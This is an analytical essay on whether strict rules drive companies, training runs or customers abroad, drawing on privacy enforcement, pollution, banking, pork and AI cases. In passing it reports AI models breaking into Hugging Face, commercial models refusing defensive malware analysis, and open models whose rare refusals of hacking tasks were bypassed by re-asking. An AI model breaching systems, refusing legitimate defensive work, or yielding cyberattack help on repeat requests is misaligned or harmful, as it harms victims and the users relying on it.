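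American lawsuits changed Clearview's conduct more than European regulators did, even though the regulators sought more money, because American courts could make the company pay. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement that gave the people in the database a 23 percent stake, then worth about $52 million, in the company.

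### DeepSeek

In January 2025, the free chatbot app from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reached the top of download charts in many countries. Its privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China. Unlike Clearview, DeepSeek had many ordinary users in the countries whose regulators objected, and those regulators tried three tools against it.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and where the data went. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data at once and opened an investigation.

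Many Italians could still use DeepSeek through its website after the order. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised Italian users clearer warnings that the chatbot can make things up. That promise would have been pointless if the Garante's order had kept Italians off the service. It also shows that DeepSeek was willing to deal with one Italian authority a year after telling another that European law did not apply, although rewriting a warning is much cheaper than moving data out of China.

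In May 2025 the office of Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to examine such notices and decide what to do. Google said it was reviewing the notice.

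Apple and Google had to consider the notice promptly, but it was not an order and they could disagree with it. This left two American companies, rather than a public authority, to decide whether DeepSeek could keep its German app users. Both have plenty of assets in Europe, which gives them a reason to take the notice seriously that DeepSeek didn't have.

South Korea got the clearest result. DeepSeek appointed a local agent there on 10 February 2025 and soon admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law when it launched. The Personal Information Protection Commission advised it to suspend the app while it made changes, and new downloads stopped on 15 February. Existing users could still use the app, and the website stayed open.

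The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. The data included the text people typed into the chatbot, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the service, and had stopped sending the text on 10 April. The commission told it to delete the text it had already sent, establish a legal basis for its overseas transfers and publish a privacy policy in Korean. The app came back on 28 April, after about ten weeks, with a revised policy.

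### Which tools changed behaviour?

Fines had the least effect. Neither Clearview nor Locatefamily appears to have paid its fine or done what the regulators wanted. These are only two companies, and regulators had reason to pick ones that were already ignoring them, but the American rule against collecting foreign penalties would protect any company in the same position.

Losing users worked better in two cases, both involving companies willing to talk. In South Korea, DeepSeek changed where it sent data. In March 2023, Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had a representative in the EU at the time but no European office. It cut off Italian users itself and restored ChatGPT four weeks later with better privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. When the Garante used much the same power against DeepSeek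 in 2025, DeepSeek replied that the law did not apply.

The halt in downloads may not have been the only reason for DeepSeek's changes in Korea. DeepSeek had appointed its Korean agent and begun cooperating before downloads stopped, so it might have made the changes anyway. The Korean requirements were also fairly easy to meet, since the app could continue sending some data abroad once it had a legal basis. A company that could comply only by rebuilding its product might leave the market instead.

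App stores are convenient for enforcement because there are only two big ones and both obey European courts. But removing an app doesn't affect the website, copies already on people's phones, or DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public. A German company can run one of these models on its own servers without sending anything to China, which would solve the problem Kamp reported but leave any dangers in the model itself.

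None of these tools would have done much about Clearview. It builds its database outside Europe and no longer sells to Europeans, so there is no app to remove and little service to block. An AI developer that trained a dangerous model abroad and never offered it in Europe would be in much the same position.

### Companies with something to seize

Foreign companies with European subsidiaries have received very large fines. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025 over transfers to China. The TikTok fine, one of the largest in the GDPR's history, made up nearly half of the €1.15 billion that national regulators imposed in 2025, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*. DeepSeek faced similar complaints about data reaching China, but unlike TikTok, which has an Irish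 subsidiary with staff, contracts and revenue, it had no European establishment, and the Berlin regulator wrote to the app stores that carried its app.

Ireland's regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it. Meta and TikTok both went to court over their fines, which can take years. Irish companies are subject to the same delay, and once a fine is confirmed, the regulator can collect it from a company with assets in the country.

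European regulators can also fine a parent company based outside Europe. In 2019 France's regulator fined Google LLC, the American company, €50 million, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the fine the following year. Google had a French office and a large French business, so it could hardly ignore the fine the way Clearview ignored its own.

Enforcement is therefore weak against firms with no assets in Europe to seize and no European business they mind losing. Most large AI companies that sell in Europe are not in that group, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have subsidiaries there. But a European office makes a company easier to fine, so a developer that can reach its users without one has a reason not to open one.

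## When do stricter home rules push an activity abroad?

A developer may stay in its home country even if the regulator could not collect a fine from it once it moved abroad, because leaving is costly. It would weigh the costs of leaving and the risk of selling illegally from abroad against the cost of complying.

### A simple decision rule

When a government introduces a safety rule, a firm can stay and comply, or move abroad, ignore the rule and keep selling to the same customers. A firm that cares only about money moves when complying would cost more than the sum of the expected fine, the expected profit lost by being shut out of the market, and the cost of moving.

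The expected fine is the full fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it and by the share the regulator collects. The expected loss from exclusion is the firm's yearly profit in that market multiplied by the chance that the government shuts it out. The cost of moving includes new premises and replacements for staff who refuse to go, spread over several years so that every figure is yearly.

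The figures below are invented, in millions of euros a year:

| | 5% chance of exclusion | 20% chance of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine (15 × 30% imposed × 20% collected) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected loss from exclusion (100 × the chance) | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of moving | 8 | 8 |
| Total cost of leaving | 13.9 | 28.9 |
| Cost of complying at home | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | Move | Stay |

The firm is indifferent when the chance of exclusion is about 11 percent, because the total cost of leaving is then also €20 million.

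The fine makes little difference here. Even if the regulator collected every fine in full, the expected fine would rise only to €4.5 million, and at a 5 percent chance of exclusion the firm would still move. With collection at 20 percent, the fine would have to be about €117 million to keep the firm at home, which is more than it earns in the market in a year. Adding €1 million to the fine raises the expected cost of leaving by €60,000, while adding one percentage point to the chance of exclusion raises it by €1 million. A government can restrict sales on its own territory by itself, but it needs a foreign court's help to collect a fine abroad, and European regulators have hardly ever had that help.

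Exclusion deters a firm from moving only if the firm earns enough in the market. If this firm made €10 million there instead of €100 million, it would move even if it were certain to be shut out, because leaving would then cost only €18.9 million.

If the law exempts foreign firms, a developer can legally avoid it by moving abroad, without risking a fine or exclusion. Moving costs €8 million, compared with €20 million for compliance. Such an exemption is therefore a much stronger reason to leave than weak enforcement of a law that covers everyone.

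A foreign rival with the same compliance costs has no moving cost, so it will ignore the rule until the chance of exclusion reaches about 19 percent. Between 11 and 19 percent, the domestic firm stays and complies while its foreign rival sells without complying. Products that break the rules could therefore take much of the home market even if no firm relocates.

The decision rule leaves out reputation, managers' ties to home and the possibility that the new host country will regulate later. It also depends on the firm's own estimate of its chance of exclusion, which may be far from the true chance. But the decision rule helps explain why strict regulation has had quite different effects in different industries.

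### Why factories mostly stayed

The pollution haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to countries with lax ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a 2017 review of studies of rules already in force, finds broad support for an effect on trade, but the effect is small and concentrated in a few sectors.

One of the studies, by the same two economists, covered 42 countries and 62 manufacturing sectors between 1996 and 2011. It used energy price differences as a stand-in for carbon price differences, since a carbon price works mainly by raising energy prices. When the price gap between two trading partners widened by 10 percent, imports rose by 0.2 percent. Energy prices explained only 0.01 percent of the variation in trade.

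The evidence on where companies build factories is mixed, and the size of the area studied seems to matter. A comparison of American states found that differences in environmental rules had no systematic effect on where new plants went. Within New York State, however, counties under strict air pollution rules received nearly 63 percent fewer relocating plants than other counties. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest this is because places within a smaller area differ less in the other things companies care about. A factory owner who moves to the next county can keep the same workers and customers, so a difference in rules may decide the move. Rules probably matter less to a decision to move abroad, which changes nearly everything else too.

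Compliance was also fairly cheap. American manufacturing plants spent an average of 0.4 percent of their turnover on it in 2005, and plants in pollution-intensive industries such as paper and steel spent about 1 percent. Few owners would move a steelworks abroad to save 1 percent of turnover.

The EU's carbon market, which makes power stations and factories pay for their emissions, gave companies a newer reason to move. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) tracked the regional emissions of 1,122 companies between 2007 and 2014, 261 of them subject to the carbon market. These companies already operated in several regions, so they should have found it easiest to move emissions, but the study found no evidence that the carbon market had shifted emissions out of Europe.

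According to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, the market did cut emissions at home, by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, while its effects on companies' economic results were insignificant or positive. But the EU gave many industrial plants free emission permits, partly to stop them from leaving, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limit their conclusion to modest differences in carbon prices. Their result gives little reason to expect a mass departure over a cheap rule, but it is much weaker evidence about an expensive one.

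### Taking the risk abroad without moving the company

A company with operations in several countries can escape a rule at home without relocating. It can do more of the restricted work where it already has staff and buildings, so moving the work costs very little. One study in the 2017 review found that when American counties came under stricter air pollution rules, multinational companies based there increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign production by 9 percent.

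Banking has some of the best evidence of this kind of shift. *When the cat's away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) studied lending to 9,613 firms, mostly small ones, in 1,976 places across 16 countries in central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking industry. It compared towns within the same country. In the Czech Republic, for instance, a Belgian bank's subsidiary dominated lending in some towns and an Austrian bank's in others. Both lent under Czech law, so a systematic difference in their lending might come from the rules in Belgium and Austria.

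In a 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues treated firms without externally audited accounts as the riskier borrowers. These firms were 6.9 percent less likely to be refused credit or discouraged from applying if the local banks' home countries had tight limits on banks' activities, such as trading securities or owning property, than if those limits were loose (the 75th versus the 25th percentile of strictness). For audited firms, the limits made no clear difference. Banks that could not take certain risks at home seem to have taken more of them abroad.

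Restrictions on competition had the opposite effect. Banks from countries that had them lent more cautiously abroad, perhaps because their protected profits at home gave them more to lose. Close supervision does not seem to have pushed risk abroad either. The effects were stronger where home supervisors were less efficient, so strict limits pushed the most risk abroad when the authority enforcing them was weak.

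The study had no data on which bank made each loan, so it assumed that firms borrowed from banks with branches in their town. An unaudited firm is also not necessarily a bad borrower. But other evidence suggests that banks respond to differences between national rules. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found that banks had moved funds to countries with fewer regulations. The link was stronger when the destination was a developed country with strong protection for property and creditors.

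### Losing customers without moving

British pig farmers stayed in Britain and lost much of their market. In 1999 Britain banned tethers and sow stalls, which are crates too narrow for a pregnant sow to turn around in. The EU did not ban stalls until 2013, and it still allows them for the first four weeks after mating. In the meantime, British shops could sell imported pork from farms that used stalls. Ministers believed that world trade rules prevented them from keeping it out, so the chance of exclusion in the decision rule was zero.

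British production of pig meat then fell by 36 percent, from 1.155 million tonnes in 1998 to 0.739 million in 2007, according to the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *The English pig industry* (2009). Over the same period, British people ate more pig meat. Britain produced 84 percent of the pig meat it consumed in 1998, but by the time of the report it imported more than half, mainly from Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany.

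How much of this came from the ban is disputed, and even the ban's cost is uncertain. According to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, the government estimated when it passed the ban in 1991 that the total cost would be about £9 million, because farmers had eight years to adapt and would have replaced many of the stalls anyway. The trade magazine Pig World later put the cost at £323 million. The industry body BPEX said the ban added 6.4p to the continuing cost of producing a kilo of pig meat, while the campaign group Compassion in World Farming said 2p and the animal charity RSPCA said there was no continuing cost.

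In 2006 a kilo of pig meat cost 108.2p to produce in Britain and 91.3p in Denmark. By the two groups' figures, the ban would explain between about an eighth and two-fifths of that gap. Danish sows also raised more piglets, 25.9 a year compared with 21.4 in Britain, though BPEX blamed part of this difference on the ban.

British pig farmers had other problems in the same decade. World pig prices slumped in 1998, swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease closed export markets in 2000 and 2001, and feed prices soared in 2007. The government also paid some farmers to give up pigs after the swine fever outbreak. Feed prices rose for Danish and Dutch farmers too, so that rise does not easily explain why British farmers lost ground to them, but the outbreaks might. The committee concluded that the early ban was "a significant factor in driving many farms out of business". That judgement seems reasonable,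 but the committee had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the ban.

Retailers could have protected the farmers by refusing pork from farms with stalls. Pig World reports that they had assured farmers they would do so, but then bought cheaper Dutch, Danish and German meat when the pound rose and Europe had a glut. Some retailers did write British welfare standards into their contracts with foreign farms. BPEX's Danish sources said meeting these standards cost the farms an extra 5 to 6p a kilo. The contracts worked as private process rules, through which a buyer can impose a home standard abroad if it is willing to pay for it.

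The effect of displacement on sows depended on which farms replaced the British ones. British farms no longer kept pregnant sows in stalls, but shoppers who switched to cheaper imported bacon may have been buying from foreign farms that still did.

### Doing less at home

Firms responded to the GDPR in another way, by cutting back on the regulated activity. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from one of the largest cloud-computing companies to compare about 16,300 European firms with about 16,400 similar American ones. By the second year after the law took effect in May 2018, the European firms were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computing power, relative to the American trend.

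By one estimate, the GDPR made data 22 percent more expensive to use but raised firms' total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. Software firms, which use more data, were at the top of that range. So a rule can change how companies work without raising their costs enough to make them leave the country.

Most of these firms would have gained little by moving anyway, because the GDPR also applies to foreign firms that sell to people in the EU. A Lyon retailer that moved its servers to Virginia would have had the same duties, and so would one that moved its whole business but still sold to French customers.

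But the study does not show whether large companies moved data or computing out of Europe. Demirer and colleagues had to exclude multinationals, which they identified by their use of data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, because the law covered only part of these companies' activity and they could respond by shifting work between regions. Among the remaining firms, European ones were no more likely than American ones to become multinational afterwards. This is mild evidence against relocation by smaller firms, but the excluded multinationals were the companies that could move work most cheaply.

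### Is AI training more like a steelworks or a loan?

Dechezleprêtre and Sato discuss research on three things that tie an industry to a place: the cost of transporting its products, the cost of its fixed plant, and the benefits of being near similar companies. Industries with weak ties are called "footloose", and averages across all industries understate how strongly footloose industries respond to rules.

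An AI developer can move a training run abroad much more easily than it can move its whole company. Data centres are as expensive and immovable as steelworks, but a developer can rent one for the few months that a training run lasts. The finished model is a file, which the developer can send to another country at almost no cost. Moving the laboratory is harder because researchers and investors cluster in a few cities, and a developer that left might lose the people who make its models good.

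That makes AI more like banking than steelmaking. A laboratory that already rents computers in several countries could move its regulated training abroad and keep its headquarters at home, as western banks kept theirs while their subsidiaries lent to riskier borrowers. How easily it could escape a rule this way depends on the rule's scope. If the rule covers only training done inside the country, the developer only has to use a data centre abroad. California's SB 53 applies to the developer wherever its computers are, so renting servers abroad would not avoid it.

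Even renting computing power abroad has limits. The largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, which few places can supply, and American export controls restrict where the chips may go. A developer also has to trust the foreign data centre to protect its model from theft. These constraints are tighter for the most capable models, so smaller training runs are probably easier to move than the ones that worry governments most.

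Compliance costs may also be quite different for AI than in the other four fields. Environmental rules cost most manufacturers less than 1 percent of their turnover, and the GDPR cost firms less than that. An AI safety rule that mainly requires documents might be similarly cheap for a large laboratory. A rule that delays each release by several months could be far more expensive, because rivals may catch up. Most of the cost of Australia's certification rule to its device makers came from delay, and their products went out of date much more slowly than AI models do.

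The closest parallel for displacement is the pork trade. A British supermarket that switched to Danish bacon had to find a new supplier and ship the meat across the North Sea, but a company that uses an AI model through an API can often switch to a foreign one by changing some of its software and testing the result. If the government does not restrict foreign models, a domestic developer could lose customers faster than British pig farmers did, even if no training moves abroad.

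## Has AI development moved abroad?

No leading AI developer is known to have moved its laboratory abroad to escape a safety rule. Many customers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, but that shift was under way long before the American government restricted any model, and low prices explain much of it. Some companies have withheld products from Europe, mostly because of privacy and competition law. The safety rules tested so far have been mild, so this is weak evidence about the effects of an expensive one.

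### The threats over California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In a letter opposing the bill, OpenAI warned that it would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state".

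OpenAI was predicting what other people would do, and did not say in that passage that it would leave itself. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that the idea of companies fleeing was a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024). The bill would have covered any business that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. A developer that moved would therefore have paid to move and still had the same duties, unless it gave up its Californian customers or gambled on weak enforcement.

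Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its effect on where companies develop AI was never tested. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires much less, mainly that developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

AI companies grew quickly in California after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By mid-June tenants had leased about 6.4 million square feet of San Francisco offices, a pace that would match the city's 1996 peak (The Real Deal, *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high*, 2026). AI start-ups accounted for much of this. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports that AI firms made up 46 percent of the demand for American tech offices and that one San Francisco district had a quarter of it. OpenAI also took a large lease in Silicon Valley (Neely, *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, 2026).

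Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by late September 2026. It has signed a 13-year lease on a San Francisco building that it will move into during 2027 (Kaufman, 2026, *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*). A company that expected California's rules to drive it out would be unlikely to sign such a long lease.

These figures rule out an exodus, but they don't show that SB 53 had no effect. Heavy investment in AI companies may have hidden one, and some start-ups might have opened elsewhere unnoticed. Office locations also don't show where the companies' computers are. SB 53 is a poor test of the 2024 warnings because it requires so little change from large developers. Stein-Perlman (2023) pointed out in the forum post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* that a rule barely slows laboratories that already do what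 it requires. The largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them to.

OpenAI's position has changed since then. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) was still warning Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". A year later, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law had not required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. OpenAI was under pressure to show that it had learned something, and it proposed a narrow definition of the incidents to be covered. Still, the duties would apply to development itself, where a developer worried about competition would probably resist them most.

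Moses notes that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory outside verification, auditors inside companies and "kill switches". If California adopted these, its rules would be closer to SB 1047, and the 2024 prediction could be tested on the kind of law it was about.

### Companies that did move

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent, is probably the best-known AI company to have changed countries. It moved its head office from China to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its staff in China. That December, Meta announced it was buying the company. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports.

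Manus had an American lead investor and relied partly on American models that their developers do not offer in China. Moving to Singapore made it easier to keep both the investor and the models, which is a good reason to move but has nothing to do with avoiding safety tests. The move also did not put Manus beyond the reach of the Chinese government, which could still take an interest in technology and people that had come from China.

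British founders have also talked about leaving. Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, an industry group, in which 43 percent said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The group's evidence to Parliament focused on shortages of skilled staff and of money for growing companies. Considering a move is also much easier than making one, so many of these founders may stay.

Leading laboratories have not moved abroad, but this doesn't refute every prediction of offshoring. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) compared AI to money laundering and to ships registered in Panama to avoid safety rules. In one example, a company that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with false stories uses a Bermuda holding company, an algorithm licensed from Ireland and a data centre in Brazil, and sends the profits to Guernsey. Nussbaum expected this mainly from smaller, less constrained organisations,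 because the large developers of the day had too much to lose. Property data can't detect such an operation, because it would be kept quiet and would not lease large offices.

### Chinese firms that train abroad

Chinese developers provide the best evidence that a company can move its training abroad without relocating. Press reports in November 2025 described Alibaba and ByteDance training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China.

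ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a South China Morning Post forecast that remote access to foreign cloud services will give Chinese companies computing power equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures cover all foreign clouds, not only those in South-East Asia, and some of the computing power will be used to run models rather than train them.

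Chip controls, not safety rules, led Chinese developers to train models abroad. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. A developer that moves training to get Western chips goes where the chips are, but one escaping a safety rule would need a place with both the chips and lighter rules.

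The Chinese case shows that a company can move its training abroad and keep its headquarters at home. If a safety rule made training at home as hard as the chip controls did, developers would probably consider training abroad too, but a requirement to publish a safety framework is a far smaller obstacle.

### Did customers switch after June 2026?

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for almost three weeks. Foreign rivals quickly took advantage, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's Lawfare analysis, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it promoted as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability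 without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order. The marketing surely was, but a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained quickly, so Z.ai would presumably have released it that summer anyway. The announcements also don't show how customers responded to the rivals' offers.

The usage figures come mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla study cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

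Most of that rise cannot be an effect of the June order, because Chinese models already had a majority of the usage by the time Graylin and Rosenwasser published on 1 July. Their figures do not separate the weeks before the order from the weeks after it. A more direct test would follow the customers who were using Fable 5 on 12 June and count how many switched to Chinese models and how many came back when Fable returned on 1 July. The order caused displacement if most of them stayed away, and only a brief interruption if most returned.

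OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy, and they probably care more about price than a bank that buys directly from Anthropic does. Traffic is also a poor measure of revenue, because a cheap model can process most of the text and earn little of the money.

The order hit Anthropic hardest, but the company's sales show no obvious damage. Its annualised revenue rose 38 percent, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by mid-August, a period that included the suspension, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Revenue might have grown faster without the order.

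Hugging Face is the clearest named case of a customer that turned to a Chinese model. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, it first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model, Hall reports. The refusals came from limits the American developers had set themselves, not from any government rule, and the limits were not meant to stop defensive work like Hugging Face's. The case shows that a developer can lose customers because of its safety measures even without a law, and that it could lose more if a law required stricter limits.

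Foreign governments may react more slowly but with larger consequences. Kahn notes that, partly because of the June order, the British government began assessing how much losing access to American models would hurt the country. If Britain turned to other suppliers, American developers would lose sales because their own government was unpredictable. This would be displacement, but it would happen even if the American safety rules cost nothing to follow.

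### Price or rules?

Chinese open-weight models are much cheaper than the American models they compete with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the difference in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It paired each open model with closed Anthropic models of roughly similar hacking ability and estimated costs from the developers' advertised prices:

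| What AISI compared | Closed American model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long simulated attack (100 million tokens, or units of text) | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Each task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Each task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

Suppose that a safety law raised Anthropic's price by 5 percent. The long attack would then cost about $89 instead of $85 with Anthropic's model, and it would still cost $46 with GLM-5.2. Few customers who had stayed at $85 would leave over the extra $4. The existing $39 gap is far larger than any price increase a documentation rule could plausibly cause.

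Safety rules can affect prices, since part of an American developer's price pays for safeguards such as monitoring, which a law might require. But monitoring can't explain a price 45 times higher than DeepSeek's. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that companies like being able to modify open-weight models and keep private data on their own servers. Customers who need this would not switch to a closed American model even if every safety rule disappeared.

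A rule that delays or withdraws a model leaves customers without the product, whereas they could still buy it if a rule only raised its price by 5 percent. So if rules do displace customers, interruptions like the one in June are the most likely cause.

### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have been more open about withholding AI products from Europe than about moving development elsewhere. In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from EU customers, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Meta paused its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts, and launched it there in March 2025.

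Meta also withheld some of its models from European developers. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it did not license the versions that can interpret images to people living in the EU or companies with their main office there. It applied the same restriction to Llama 4 in 2025. The restriction did not cover end users of products built on the models, so a firm in Singapore could build an app on one of them and sell it in Spain, but a firm based in Madrid could not legally build the same app.

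These decisions mostly concerned personal data and competition, and Meta complained about European regulation in general. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so Apple and Meta were not yet bound by them, though Meta may have had them in mind. Meta later refused to sign the EU's code of practice for these models.

OpenAI's chief executive talked of leaving the EU in 2023 but dropped the idea within days. In an August 2025 letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) said it was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the EU's code of practice. It also suggested that California avoid duplicating such requirements, so by then OpenAI was using the European rules to argue for simpler American ones.

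Europe's loss of access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 was Washington's doing, so European regulation had no part in it.

### Do safety rules handicap American firms?

Kahn reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, argues that an AI regulator would make models wait in long queues for testing and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", where Sacks expects no similar limits. According to Abiri, OpenAI made a similar argument to the federal government in March 2025, warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development to places with minimal oversight.

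Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China has regulated AI for years. Its rules on recommendation algorithms date from 2021, those on deepfakes from 2022 and those on generative AI from 2023. By the end of 2025 more than 700 large models had completed the required filing. Kahn adds that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's.

This shows that Sacks is wrong if he is claiming that China leaves its developers alone. It doesn't show whether Chinese developers face a comparable constraint on dangerous work. China exempts models that are never released to the public, so its rules would not delay a laboratory's most powerful internal model.

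Abiri cites Baidu's long wait to release ERNIE Bot as evidence that Chinese firms carry a real burden, but also says that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. A process that takes weeks does little to slow China, but one that takes half a year can slow firms a great deal, which would make Sacks's worry about queues reasonable.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed some exports. They argue that a country racing to build the best models at any cost would not refuse better chips. But China did this to create demand for its own chips, which could equally be the choice of a government that expects a long race and doesn't want to depend on its rival.

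Abiri argues more broadly that good regulation costs firms little and sometimes helps them. Companies in a British sandbox, a scheme for testing financial products under supervision, reportedly got authorised 40 percent faster than usual and raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But companies that finished the sandbox were presumably stronger to begin with, and the usual authorisation process is itself regulation. The comparison therefore shows that one regulatory process can be faster than another, not that regulated firms move as fast as unregulated ones. Abiri also concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing estimates that America's Dodd-Frank banking law added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

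Abiri notes that the American drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That is a great improvement for a drug company, whose product can sell for decades, but an AI model that waited 9.9 months would probably be outdated when it went on sale. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed compulsory testing modelled on drug approval. Whether such testing would handicap American developers depends on how long it took.

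American developers have already tolerated the shorter kind of delay. The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI voluntarily stopped some of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn. OpenAI does not seem to have lost its position because of either delay.

Graylin and Rosenwasser favour regulation but accept that Europe's lack of leading AI companies shows the risk of too much of it. They add that a shortage of venture capital made the problem worse. Abiri follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who mainly blames capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Bradford's explanation seems more likely for AI, since American laboratories were far ahead before Europe had any AI law in force.

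### How much dangerous capability could move?

Regulatory arbitrage is most worrying if a domestic rule leads to less careful developers gaining dangerous capabilities they would not otherwise have had. Two useful measurements are how far open models trail closed ones and how much computing power China has.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, five times each, and on simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

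The estimate covers only hacking and only two open models. AISI made no special effort to bring out their full ability, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The lag may also grow again, because AISI does not know whether open models will repeat the leap that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The estimate compares open models with closed ones, but the leading open models are Chinese, so it is a fair rough guide to what a foreign customer could download.

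A domestic rule that delays American models by two weeks uses up roughly a tenth of a four-month lead over Chinese models. A ten-month review would use up all of it, and customers could download an equally capable Chinese model before the American one came out. But much of the capability spreads worldwide within months whatever American regulators do, so the rule would not cause that spread.

Customers who switched would also get weaker safeguards. AISI found that the open models hardly ever refused its hacking tasks, and that it could get past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind in safety. Products therefore become more dangerous when customers switch, even if the foreign model is slightly less capable.

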